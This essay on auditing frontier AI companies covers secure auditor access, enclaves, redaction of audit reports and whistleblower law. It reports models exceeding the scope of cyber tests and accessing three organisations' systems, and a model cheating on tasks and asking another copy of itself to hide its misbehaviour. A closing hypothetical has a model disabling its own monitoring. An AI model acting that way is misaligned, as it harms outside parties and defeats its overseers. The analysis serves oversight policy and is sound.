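Outside testers had serious security failures in 2026, though none came from a stolen or leaked secret. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet through an outside evaluator's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of outside cyber tests, one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the other at Irregular. In each case the models had reduced safeguards so that the testers could measure their full abilities.

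AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a single exercise. In 10 of them, models took a total of 19 actions outside the test that AISI had not sanctioned. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI shut down the tests within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm. Monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran might have caught the problem days earlier, but AISI had none.

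Irregular had meant to seal its test environment off from the internet but had misconfigured it. It notified OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and began repairs. It also reported related incidents involving other developers' models.

Stricter vetting would not have prevented these incidents. AISI already checks its staff, and it found and publicly disclosed the problem itself. The incidents also put strangers at risk, whereas vetting mostly protects the developer's secrets.

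OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to outside testing, covering how it agrees the scope of a test, when it allows internet access or reduced safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. Its August statement did not set fixed requirements.

Anthropic went further. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

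- Run tests in a hardened, sealed environment with no internet access by default, and verify the set-up before every evaluation.
- Check beforehand, under close human supervision, that the environment holds and that the model can complete the task.
- State in every prompt what the model may and may not access.
- Monitor each run continuously, and end it and alert a person if the model leaves the agreed scope.

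By September Anthropic was calling these requirements for partners. None of them concerns who the evaluator's staff are. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope. This gives the developer some influence over the test's design. A small evaluator may also find it expensive to monitor thousands of runs as they happen.

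Anthropic accepted part of the blame. It had relied largely on how the test environment was configured, with no further layers of defence, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now follows the same practices in its own tests.

### Matching the safeguards to the access

The most detailed attempt to match safeguards to auditors is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and the security field. It rates how much each type of access would help someone steal a model, work out how to rebuild it, tamper with it, get round its safety training or use it to cause harm. It also rates the risk of accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues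 after a project ends. A "high" rating means the attack or compromise would be significantly harder without that access.

The table shows the risks with the highest rating for six types of access, and some of the safeguards proposed against them.

| What the auditor can do | Highest-rated risks | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Getting round safety training | Time-limited testing, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
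| Read weights and internal computations | Theft, accidental exposure | Protected hardware, environments that block exports, session logs, staff screening |
| Change the weights | Tampering, getting round safety training, harmful use, lingering access | Sandboxed fine-tuning, vetting, credentials that expire automatically |
| See training data | Rebuilding the model, accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval, limited interfaces, security training |
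| See test results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling, duty to report incidents |
| Reach the computers that run the model | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions, regular checks on who still has access |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and many of their examples come from other fields because companies have disclosed few auditing incidents. Google funded the work. Their list of safeguards has no entry for tampering with a model, although they consider permission to change the weights the riskiest kind of access. They focused on people who attack systems or make mistakes and mostly left aside models that misbehave unprompted, which was the problem in the outside cyber tests two months later.

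The framework still includes staff screening as one defence against theft and vetting as one defence against harmful use. For the other risks, the proposals rely on measures that apply to everyone, such as training, expiring credentials and limited permissions. A background check does little about several of the risks in the table, because an honest evaluator can lose a password as easily as a dishonest one.

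The summary on RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* page warns companies not to "let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". The warning is necessary because the paper's table gives every type of access at least one medium or high risk rating, and the ratings don't count what an auditor might discover. A company could therefore use the table to justify refusing any audit request. To weigh a request properly, the company also has to consider what could go wrong without an outside audit.

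### Supervised rooms and company machines

The simplest substitute for vetting is to let auditors read sensitive material but not take it away. In February 2023, Meta instead sent copies of its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had approved. Hurel and colleagues recount that the full model, including the weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta's approval process gave it no control over the copies once it had handed them over.

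Charnock and colleagues describe several kinds of supervised room already used in other fields. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank provides a lockable room with workstations where inspectors can read the relevant systems but not change them. When experts in an American patent lawsuit need to read the other side's source code, they use a secured computer at a law firm, which logs every inspection, and they can't copy the files. Companies negotiating a merger put competitively sensitive data in a "clean room" from which nobody can remove material.

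An AI company could combine these methods. An evaluator would hand in their phone at the door, log in to a company machine that opens only the systems in the agreed scope, and write their notes on that machine. At the end of the day, someone would check the notes for secrets before releasing them. Researchers who work with confidential health records already expect this kind of check. A lawyer or a neutral third party could hold the notes until they were released. The evaluator's login would expire when the visit ended.

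This works well against someone who wants to copy the weights, because the files are enormous and anything leaving the room has to go past the person checking the notes. Under US rules for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence, supervision replaces only part of vetting. Visitors without a clearance may enter if cleared staff escort them constantly, which makes their presence safer, but they still can't read the secrets.

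### Measurements instead of weights

Another approach is to give the auditor only the results of measurements, with no access to the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a standard interface that would provide analytical signals from inside the model. A controlled exit would limit how much information could leave.

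Suppose an auditor has built a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal computations for a pattern that tends to accompany deception. The auditor would submit the probe and 1,000 test questions. The interface would run both next to the model and return a score for each question. The auditor would learn which answers set off the probe without seeing the computations.

The system needs a limit on what leaves it because measurements can reveal more than they seem to. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered a complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models, using answers from the company's public interface, for less than $20. But a strict limit would make it impractical to extract a whole frontier model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes, so copying it at one megabyte a day would take a million days, or about 2,700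 years.

The same megabyte could hold 5,000 sentences of 200 characters each. A limit on volume therefore protects the weights very well, but does almost nothing to protect a training method or a security flaw that can be described in one sentence.

The interface also restricts the auditor to questions that its designers anticipated. No list of approved measurements would have covered the flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. The underlying hardware is ready for use, according to the paper, but someone still has to build and test the interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly points to a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what companies have implemented.

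### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Auditors also need to keep their held-out tests from developers. When auditors run a test through a company's ordinary interface, the company can read the questions, which could end up in training data by accident even if the company promises not to keep them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly.

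A trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from whoever operates the machine. Trask and colleagues explain how an audit could use one:

1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The maker also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
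2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a fingerprint of it, and the chip signs the list of fingerprints.
4. The developer and the auditor each compare the list with the software they have agreed to trust. If the source code is public, either of them can rebuild the software and check that it produces the same fingerprint.
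5. If everything matches, the developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted.
6. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results. Someone then shuts the enclave down.

The code can itself contain secrets, which makes it harder for both sides to approve it. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only basic operations from an approved list. An operation that adds two numbers, for example, gives away nothing and can't send data out of the enclave.

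Google, the nonprofits OpenMined and AVERI, the benchmark organisation MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used enclaves to test a real product, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The test used private MLCommons questions about dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and a private Singaporean set about harmful content. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first use of enclaves to hide one organisation's proprietary, frontier-class model and another's closed test from each other's owners. A trial in 2024 had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five sample questions. The protection slows the computation by less than 5 per cent. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

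The auditors in the pilot still had to trust Google a good deal. Part of Gemini's code was proprietary, and rewriting it was too big a task for the pilot, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect everything. Google also owned the cloud and ran the services that signed and checked the enclave's report, so it was vouching for its own machine. The test used a small model on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models would need a cluster of protected machines.

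Enclaves also have weaknesses that no contract can fix. In October 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server, which a cloud company has. This weakens Trask and colleagues' argument that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to see inside an enclave.

### Replacing the human reader

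An enclave can also hold an openly available language model that reads company records so that no outside person has to. The developer and the auditor would sign a plan that specifies the data, the question and the form of the answer. A simple program would then release only a yes or a no, which is one bit of information. An auditor could ask every week, for example, whether any training run had rewarded a model for how its private reasoning looked, because such rewards can teach a model to hide its thinking.

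The company has little need to vet the auditor for a check like this, because the auditor never sees the records. But the company would know exactly which model was reading them, and could test wording on an identical copy until it found some that fooled the model. The two sides could make this harder by agreeing on several models and choosing one at random for each check. If the model raised a false alarm, the company could clear itself by submitting further evidence to the enclave.

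A more basic problem is that the enclave can only prove what happened to the data it received. It can't show that the company sent all its records, or that no other training run happened elsewhere. Somebody would still have to go inside the company to find out where the records come from, choose the right question for the enclave to answer, and return regularly to check that the feed was complete. These systems exist only as early demonstrations. If they mature, they could take over repetitive checks once an embedded evaluator has worked out what to look for, which would leave fewer jobs that need a highly vetted person.

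### Who watches the auditor?

The company runs most of the on-site controls. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers log evaluators' activity, monitor it against the approved scope and screen what leaves the building. Those measures help catch spies, but they also let the company follow an honest investigation as it happens. If the logs show that an evaluator has spent two days on the records of one monitoring failure, managers will know what the report is likely to say before anyone has written it. They could prepare a rebuttal or work out which employee tipped the evaluator off. Evaluators who know this may avoid opening the files most awkward for the company.

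The company could give its security team the logs of the auditors' activity and forbid the staff under audit to see them. It would be better for an outside party to hold the logs and open them only if there were evidence of a breach, although a theft in progress might then go unnoticed for longer. Automatic alerts for a few clear warning signs, such as an attempt to copy weights, would reduce that risk without showing the company everything else the auditors read. Auditors could also prepare their tests on their own computers and run them in an enclave, so they never had to type the questions into a company laptop.

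### What an auditor remembers

Security measures cannot make an evaluator forget how a company trains its models. Charnock and colleagues warned in January that evaluators could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one company to another. The risk grows when the same organisation audits several developers, as METR does. METR's project walls and codenames can stop its teams from sharing files and conversations, but only if different people work on each project, and METR has too few staff to separate many projects this way.

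Even with tighter security, the company still needs to know whether a person has a reason to pass on what they learn, such as a job offer from a competitor, and it still needs cooling-off periods and a duty of confidentiality. It can drop many of the other checks. For example, it has little reason to ask about the foreign relatives of an auditor who only sends questions to an enclave and receives scores, or of one who works through a narrow measurement interface. The case for thorough vetting is strongest for people who could change the weights or administer the security controls, including many of the company's own staff.

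The federal court in Northern California strikes a similar compromise in its model order for patent and other lawsuits that involve highly sensitive technology. The order keeps source code on a locked-down computer and also vets the people who see it. Each side must name its experts and list their recent employers before those experts see anything, and the other side can object. An optional clause bars anyone who has seen the technical secrets from helping to draft related patents until two years after the case ends.

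## What can an auditor bound by confidentiality tell the public?

Even auditors who work in a secure room leave knowing things they have promised not to repeat, and many auditors must show the developer a draft before they publish. They have still published a good deal under these terms, some of it unflattering to the companies, but readers mostly struggle to judge what is missing.

### What companies have cut so far

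In October 2025, METR published its review of the retraining tests that OpenAI ran on its open-weight model gpt-oss. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for the text. OpenAI also limited the scope to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's own table adds up to eight, and METR was able to publish the lower count.

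The one material change OpenAI asked for was to remove a comparison between the published paper on the tests and an earlier draft, because it regards pre-release drafts as confidential. METR had urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches "High" capability, one of the danger levels in the company's safety policy, and made the comparison when discussing OpenAI's response. METR removed it and said that its conclusions and takeaways did not change. It said the same of its GPT-5 report, which had gone through a similar review.

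The cut was small, but it removed a comparison related to the only urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully carried out. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them. Without the comparison, readers can't tell whether OpenAI described its criteria more or less clearly in the final paper than in the draft. They know about the cut only because METR disclosed it in a footnote.

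In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on similar terms. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, although a communications team normally protects a company's reputation and isn't an obvious choice to check for trade secrets. The published report still included unfavourable findings. METR had caught the model cheating on tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Depending on how METR counted the cheating, the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 11 hours, or half of those that take more than 270 hours. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and METR included these in the report.

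METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR made no changes that it considered problematic. But it warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR had also needed OpenAI's approval for its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

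Anthropic made much heavier cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

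METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the protected information. Much of the evidence it could not discuss had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts, who never saw this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

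Even so, METR could correct the impression the company had given. Alongside the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared a private version of its August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

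*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, Anthropic said the speedup was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An auditor without access to the private account could not have made that correction.

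### Anthropic's data pilot

Anthropic accepted narrower review rights when it let outsiders study how people use Claude. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026) describes a pilot with METR and two university laboratories, at Stanford and Oxford. Each group wrote questions about users' conversations. Claude answered them for a sample of about 250,000 conversations per group, then sorted the answers into clusters and described each cluster. The researchers received the descriptions and counts, but not the conversations.

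The agreements limited Anthropic's review to four grounds:

- users' privacy
- information that could help people break Anthropic's usage policies
- Anthropic's confidential information
- the accuracy of the research

Anthropic's staff read every cluster before handing it over, and gave a brief reason for each one they redacted or removed.

| Partner | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
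|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Where clusters described misuse, Anthropic removed only the details of how users had bypassed its safeguards and kept what they had been trying to do. The Oxford figures omit one question, which Anthropic removed because it suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading clusters. The partners had about 60 days to analyse the data and write up their findings. Anthropic then asked for some corrections to how they described its method, but had no say over their conclusions. It also published the data exactly as the partners received it, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

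These terms are better than the ones METR had at OpenAI, and Anthropic's own social scientists, not its communications staff, made the final decision on what to share. But the pilot was an easier case because it concerned products already on sale and Anthropic chose groups it knew and trusted. A company could also stretch the meaning of "confidential information" and "accuracy".

Anthropic removed clusters from the data before its partners saw it, so none of them could judge whether the missing clusters mattered. An auditor who has read the removed material can at least tell readers how much the conclusions depend on it, as METR could in the November assessment.

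### Why a rarely used right still matters

METR has reported that its conclusions did not change after OpenAI reviewed its reports on GPT-5, gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is mildly reassuring, but a company that interfered with 30 per cent of reports would still leave three in a row untouched about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). If a company blocked a report completely, there would be no published footnote to disclose it.

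Readers can conclude less from a clean report if the company can interfere with the auditor's findings. Suppose an auditor examines 100 models, 20 of which have a serious problem. The auditor catches 80 per cent of the problems and never raises a false alarm, so it finds 16 and misses four. The table shows what readers can conclude from a clean report if the company can turn none, half or all of the adverse findings into clean reports.

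| | None suppressed | Half suppressed | All suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reports on sound models | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Clean reports on problems the auditor missed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Clean reports on problems the auditor found | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| All clean reports | 84 | 92 | 100 |
| Clean reports on models with a problem | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Chance of a problem after a clean report | 4 ÷ 84 = 5% | 12 ÷ 92 = 13% | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |

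Before the audit, any given model had a 20 per cent chance of having a serious problem. If the company can suppress every adverse finding, a clean report gives the reader no reason to change that estimate.

Readers rarely know which column applies. Suppose they think there is a one in ten chance that the company would suppress every bad finding, and a nine in ten chance that it would suppress none. On average 1.6 of the 16 findings would then be suppressed, and the chance of a problem after a clean report would be 5.6 ÷ 85.6, or 6.5 per cent. That is over a third higher than with no suppression, even though the company is probably honest. If a company has the right to suppress findings, sensible readers will therefore discount its good reports, even if it is honest and never uses that right.

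A company could also use the right rarely but on the findings that matter most. If it suppressed only the worst of the 16, the chance of a problem after a clean report would rise only from 4.8 to 5.9 per cent, but the public would lose the finding it most needed. A count of requested edits would also miss any passages that an auditor left out of the draft because they expected the company to refuse them.

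### What needs to stay secret

Some secrecy protects the public, as when an auditor has instructions for making a pathogen or knows of a security flaw that engineers have not yet fixed. Keeping trade secrets mainly protects the company, but competitors could also use those secrets to build more capable models sooner. Anthropic gave that reason for its November cuts. The company may well be sincere, although one that simply wanted to keep its lead could give the same reason.

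The other argument for confidentiality is that companies would not give auditors deep access without it. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to share technical details in confidence, and reasonable for them to check reports for accidental leaks.

Suppose, in the same example, that an auditor who signs nothing can test only the public product, and so catches 30 per cent of the problems instead of 80. It finds six of the 20 and misses 14, so the chance of a problem after a clean report is 14 ÷ 94, or 15 per cent. For the auditor with deep access, the chance was 13 per cent, even with half of its findings suppressed. That auditor reported 40 per cent of the problems, so on these numbers its clean reports are more reliable unless the independent tester can catch more than 40 per cent. Nobody has measured the real catch rates, and the comparison leaves out any problems that the company quietly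 fixes after a suppressed finding.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, its guidance for a network of government AI institutes, Canada's industry department (ISED) recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, they should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model tested and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. ISED also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need full details of a flaw to fix it.

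| What the evaluator has | What the public should get | Who may see more |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks | How the evaluator built and checked the set, possibly with invented examples | Vetted people with a legitimate need |
| Methods of getting round a model's safeguards | A general description that does not help attackers | The developer and government institutes, by secure transfer |
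| Test questions that developers could train on | Only part of the set | Impartial outsiders, who can keep the rest and test with it |

An auditor can tell readers a lot without revealing confidential material. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent. Publishing those numbers doesn't reveal any of the questions, and the interval gives readers reason not to make much of a rival model's score of 87.

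ISED's guidance does not list trade secrets among the reasons for withholding information. That doesn't mean auditors should publish training methods, because the guidance covers evaluators of every kind, including many who test public products and never learn company secrets. But the omission suggests that companies should give the reason for each redaction. Readers can reasonably accept a redaction that withholds instructions for making a weapon. They have more reason to be suspicious of one that protects a competitive advantage, because the company that made it also benefits from it.

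OpenAI's terms forbid Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, a much broader restriction than ISED's reasons justify. Transluce could publish the number of tests such a model failed without helping an attacker. A competitor might learn something about OpenAI's next release from that number, but that is a commercial concern.

### The statement of working conditions

The remedies that auditors and researchers propose can be tested on the middle column of the example. In that column, the company suppresses half of the adverse findings, and the chance of a problem after a clean report is 13 per cent.

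An auditor bound by confidentiality can publish a statement of its working conditions, which Apollo Research considers an essential part of its pilot at OpenAI. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard template that includes who the auditors are, how they were selected and paid, what access and time they had, and how their report was reviewed.

Suppose that auditors must state when a company's cuts affected their conclusions, so the eight adverse reports that the company turned into clean ones now carry a warning. Companies also cut real trade secrets from honest reports, so suppose that a quarter of the 84 honestly clean reports, or 21, carry the same warning. On average, one of those 21 would be for a model with a problem that the auditor missed. Nine of the 29 models whose reports carry a warning would then have a problem, or 31 per cent, compared with three of the other 63, or 5 per cent.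 Readers can trust the reports without a warning as much as if the company could not suppress anything, and they know to be wary of the rest.

This works only if warnings are fairly rare. If every auditor attached the same paragraph about redactions to every report, all 92 clean reports would look alike, and the chance of a problem would be back at 13 per cent. METR's table of missing evidence is much more useful than a general disclaimer because it shows readers which findings each cut affects. The company must also be unable to block the statement, as OpenAI could have done under the terms in its 2025 contract excerpts.

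### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum published its AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so it helped write the standard it will use to report on its own pilot. METR and SecureBio were also early adopters.

The main independence requirements Bak-Coleman quotes are that the developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist at the end covers whether any staff on the evaluation are also working for the developer or its direct competitors.

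Both requirements protect the auditor's catch rate, but neither restricts what a company can cut from a report. Suppose an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company looks less hard and catches only 60 per cent of the problems. Out of 20 problems, it finds 12 and misses eight, so a clean report leaves a 9 per cent chance (8 ÷ 88) that there is a problem, even if the company cuts nothing. Suppressing a quarter of a diligent auditor's findings would have the same effect.

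Bak-Coleman's cases suggest that the checklist misses some of these people. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was "No". He links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required. Another METR report evaluated OpenAI with the help of a researcher who had recently left the company, and its checklist didn't mention the researcher's previous job. The scientific journal PNAS requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months, and adding a similar period to AEF-1 would be an easy fix.

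A competitor's control over an auditor may be harder to deal with. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

### Apollo's principles

Apollo Research's September 2026 principles centre on testing a developer's safety claims and reporting on them publicly. Apollo considers the principles a minimal starting point and based many of them on auditing in other high-stakes industries.

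When the public knows in advance which claims an auditor will check, it is harder for a company to suppress a finding unnoticed. Each claim needs a verdict, so readers see a gap if the company blocks the auditor from reporting a problem. Suppose the eight suppressed findings become eight claims with no verdict, and ten sound models also have no verdict because the auditor ran out of time or access. The chance of a problem is then 4 ÷ 74, or about 5 per cent, after a favourable verdict, and 8 ÷ 18, or 44 per cent, where the verdict is missing.

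A developer can weaken an audit by wording its claims narrowly. It might claim only that its models have never tampered with one particular monitoring system, and an honest auditor could confirm this even if the models had tampered with another. An auditor that is free to describe its working conditions can point out that the claim is narrow, but can't verify a broader one without the evidence. A developer can also prevent a verdict by restricting access, so the auditor needs to explain each missing verdict. Apollo did this when it complained about the scope of its work at OpenAI.

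### A full copy for the board or a regulator

Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for embedded evaluators at every frontier company to have prompt, unfiltered communication with the board.

In the example, giving the board a confidential copy doesn't change any published report, so its effect depends on whether the board acts. If the board made the company fix all eight suppressed problems before release, only four of the 92 models with clean reports, or 4 per cent, would still have a problem. The figure would be 9 per cent if the company fixed half of the eight, and 13 per cent if it fixed none. Readers wouldn't know which had happened. A company's board may also share its managers' interest in launching on time.

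A regulator that receives a copy of the full findings has less reason than the developer to protect the launch and, depending on its powers, could order changes. But if it kept the copy confidential, as US regulators do with their bank ratings, the public would learn nothing more. The copy is most useful when a public statement names the body that received the full findings and gives the date, so that people can later ask that body what it did.

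### Deadlines and a short list of grounds

A company can suppress a finding by never finishing its review. The forum's signatories want a time-limited redaction process. If the contract allowed 30 days for review and treated silence as consent, findings the company had not responded to would become public after a month. If the company had suppressed all eight findings in the example by delay, this deadline would reduce the chance of a problem after a clean report from 13 per cent back to 5 per cent. A deadline would not prevent cuts that the company makes on time. Security flaws would need a separate rule, perhaps publication once engineers have repaired them or after a fixed number of months, whichever comes first.

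The deadline also has to be short, because after a three-month review an auditor might be describing a model that few people still use.

The signatories would also allow redactions only to protect critical interests in five areas: intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. That is much narrower than Anthropic's right in the November assessment to remove anything non-public. Suppose only two of the eight suppressed findings fell within these areas. The company would have to allow publication of the other six, and the chance of a problem after a clean report would be 6 ÷ 86, or 7 per cent.

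A short list of permitted grounds for cuts can allow almost as many cuts as no list if a company reads one of those grounds, "intellectual property", broadly. Anthropic could probably have defended many of its November cuts on that ground, since it said they protected information useful to other developers.

METR's terms with Anthropic point to a stronger rule, under which the company can redact evidence but never the conclusion. In the example, all 16 adverse findings would then reach the public, some with little or no published evidence, and a clean report would again leave a 5 per cent chance of a problem. The rule would not cover a conclusion that reveals a secret, such as the existence of an unannounced model, but an auditor could usually word such a conclusion more generally.

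The example assumes that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If a developer has redacted most of the evidence, readers can't check that assumption, and the developer can't publicly rebut a finding it thinks is wrong without revealing the same secrets. A second auditor could read the unredacted evidence and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion. When the evidence is as ambiguous as METR's was in November, readers would learn more from two organisations that disagreed than from either one alone.

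## When may an auditor break confidentiality?

Redactions usually remove some detail, but a confidentiality agreement could hide a serious danger. Suppose an evaluator works inside an AI company on terms like Transluce's at OpenAI. An engineer mentions that a model used only inside the company has been switching off part of its own monitoring. The evaluator checks the logs and finds four cases in a month. The company's safety lead blames a faulty software tool and plans to keep using the model to help train its successor. The evaluator believes the model is hiding its behaviour and could pass this tendency on to the successor. The agreement forbids publishing any results about the model.

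An evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement might expose a real danger, or might reveal company secrets because of what turns out to be a software bug.

### Raising it inside the company

The evaluator takes almost no legal risk by using the route in the contract, which leads from the company contact to executives and the board's safety committee. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its safety committee could require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. In this example the company isn't releasing the model, so the committee would have to order other measures.

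No law protects the evaluator's access at this stage. The company can decline to extend the project or reject the evaluator next time, and may not have to give a reason. The engineer is in a slightly better position. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for safety reports and send the person reporting a monthly update. But only the developer's own employees who work on such risks can use the channel.

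### Which laws protect a report to a government?

If the committee sides with the safety lead, the evaluator might turn to a government. The table shows the main laws that could protect a report.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 USC 1833(b) | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | A federal, state or local official, or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
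| Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Any individual | A possible breach of securities law | SEC staff |
| California SB 53 | The developer's employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company who can deal with it |
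| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, and self-employed contractors with no staff of their own | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied through the AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors' staff | A breach of the AI Act | The company's own channel, a public authority and, under some conditions, the public |

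The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives American evaluators the best protection. It grants them immunity from criminal and civil liability under trade secret law, regardless of who employs them or whether they are paid. Companies must also disclose this immunity in confidentiality agreements with their employees, which for this purpose include contractors and consultants.

The evaluator must suspect a violation of law, and a dangerous model is not in itself illegal. But failing to report one may violate SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the company let the 15 days pass, the evaluator could suspect that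 it had broken the law, though the company would reply that a faulty tool does not amount to deception.

The immunity covers only trade secret law, so the company could still sue for breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce the contract against someone who made such a report, but the evaluator would find out only after the company had sued. The act protects an "individual", so it is unclear whether an organisation that signed the agreement, such as METR or Transluce, would have the same immunity.

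Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers more than employees, and in 2024 JPMorgan paid an $18 million penalty over agreements that discouraged its customers from going to the SEC. But the evaluator could use the rule only if the problem also affected investors, for example because the company had raised money while claiming to monitor every copy of its models.

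SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover outside evaluators, even though evaluators assess the risks the act addresses. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who did this work, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 also sets a high threshold for reports of dangers that aren't illegal: the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). An employee who reports that the developer broke the act doesn't have to meet that threshold.

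New York's law might help a freelance evaluator who works there. It would do little for an auditing organisation's staff, because it mainly protects people from their own employer, and retaliation would probably come from the AI company.

The EU's rules suit auditors better than any American rules. Since 2 August 2026 the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors' staff and organisations connected with the person who reports, and a contract can't waive its protections. Retaliation includes cancelling a contract for services, so a company that ended an audit to punish a report could be breaking the law. But the AI Act mostly covers models that developers place on the EU market, so a model used only inside the company might fall outside it. An evaluator in San Francisco would also struggle to use a European country's whistleblower law against a Californian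 company.

### Going to the public

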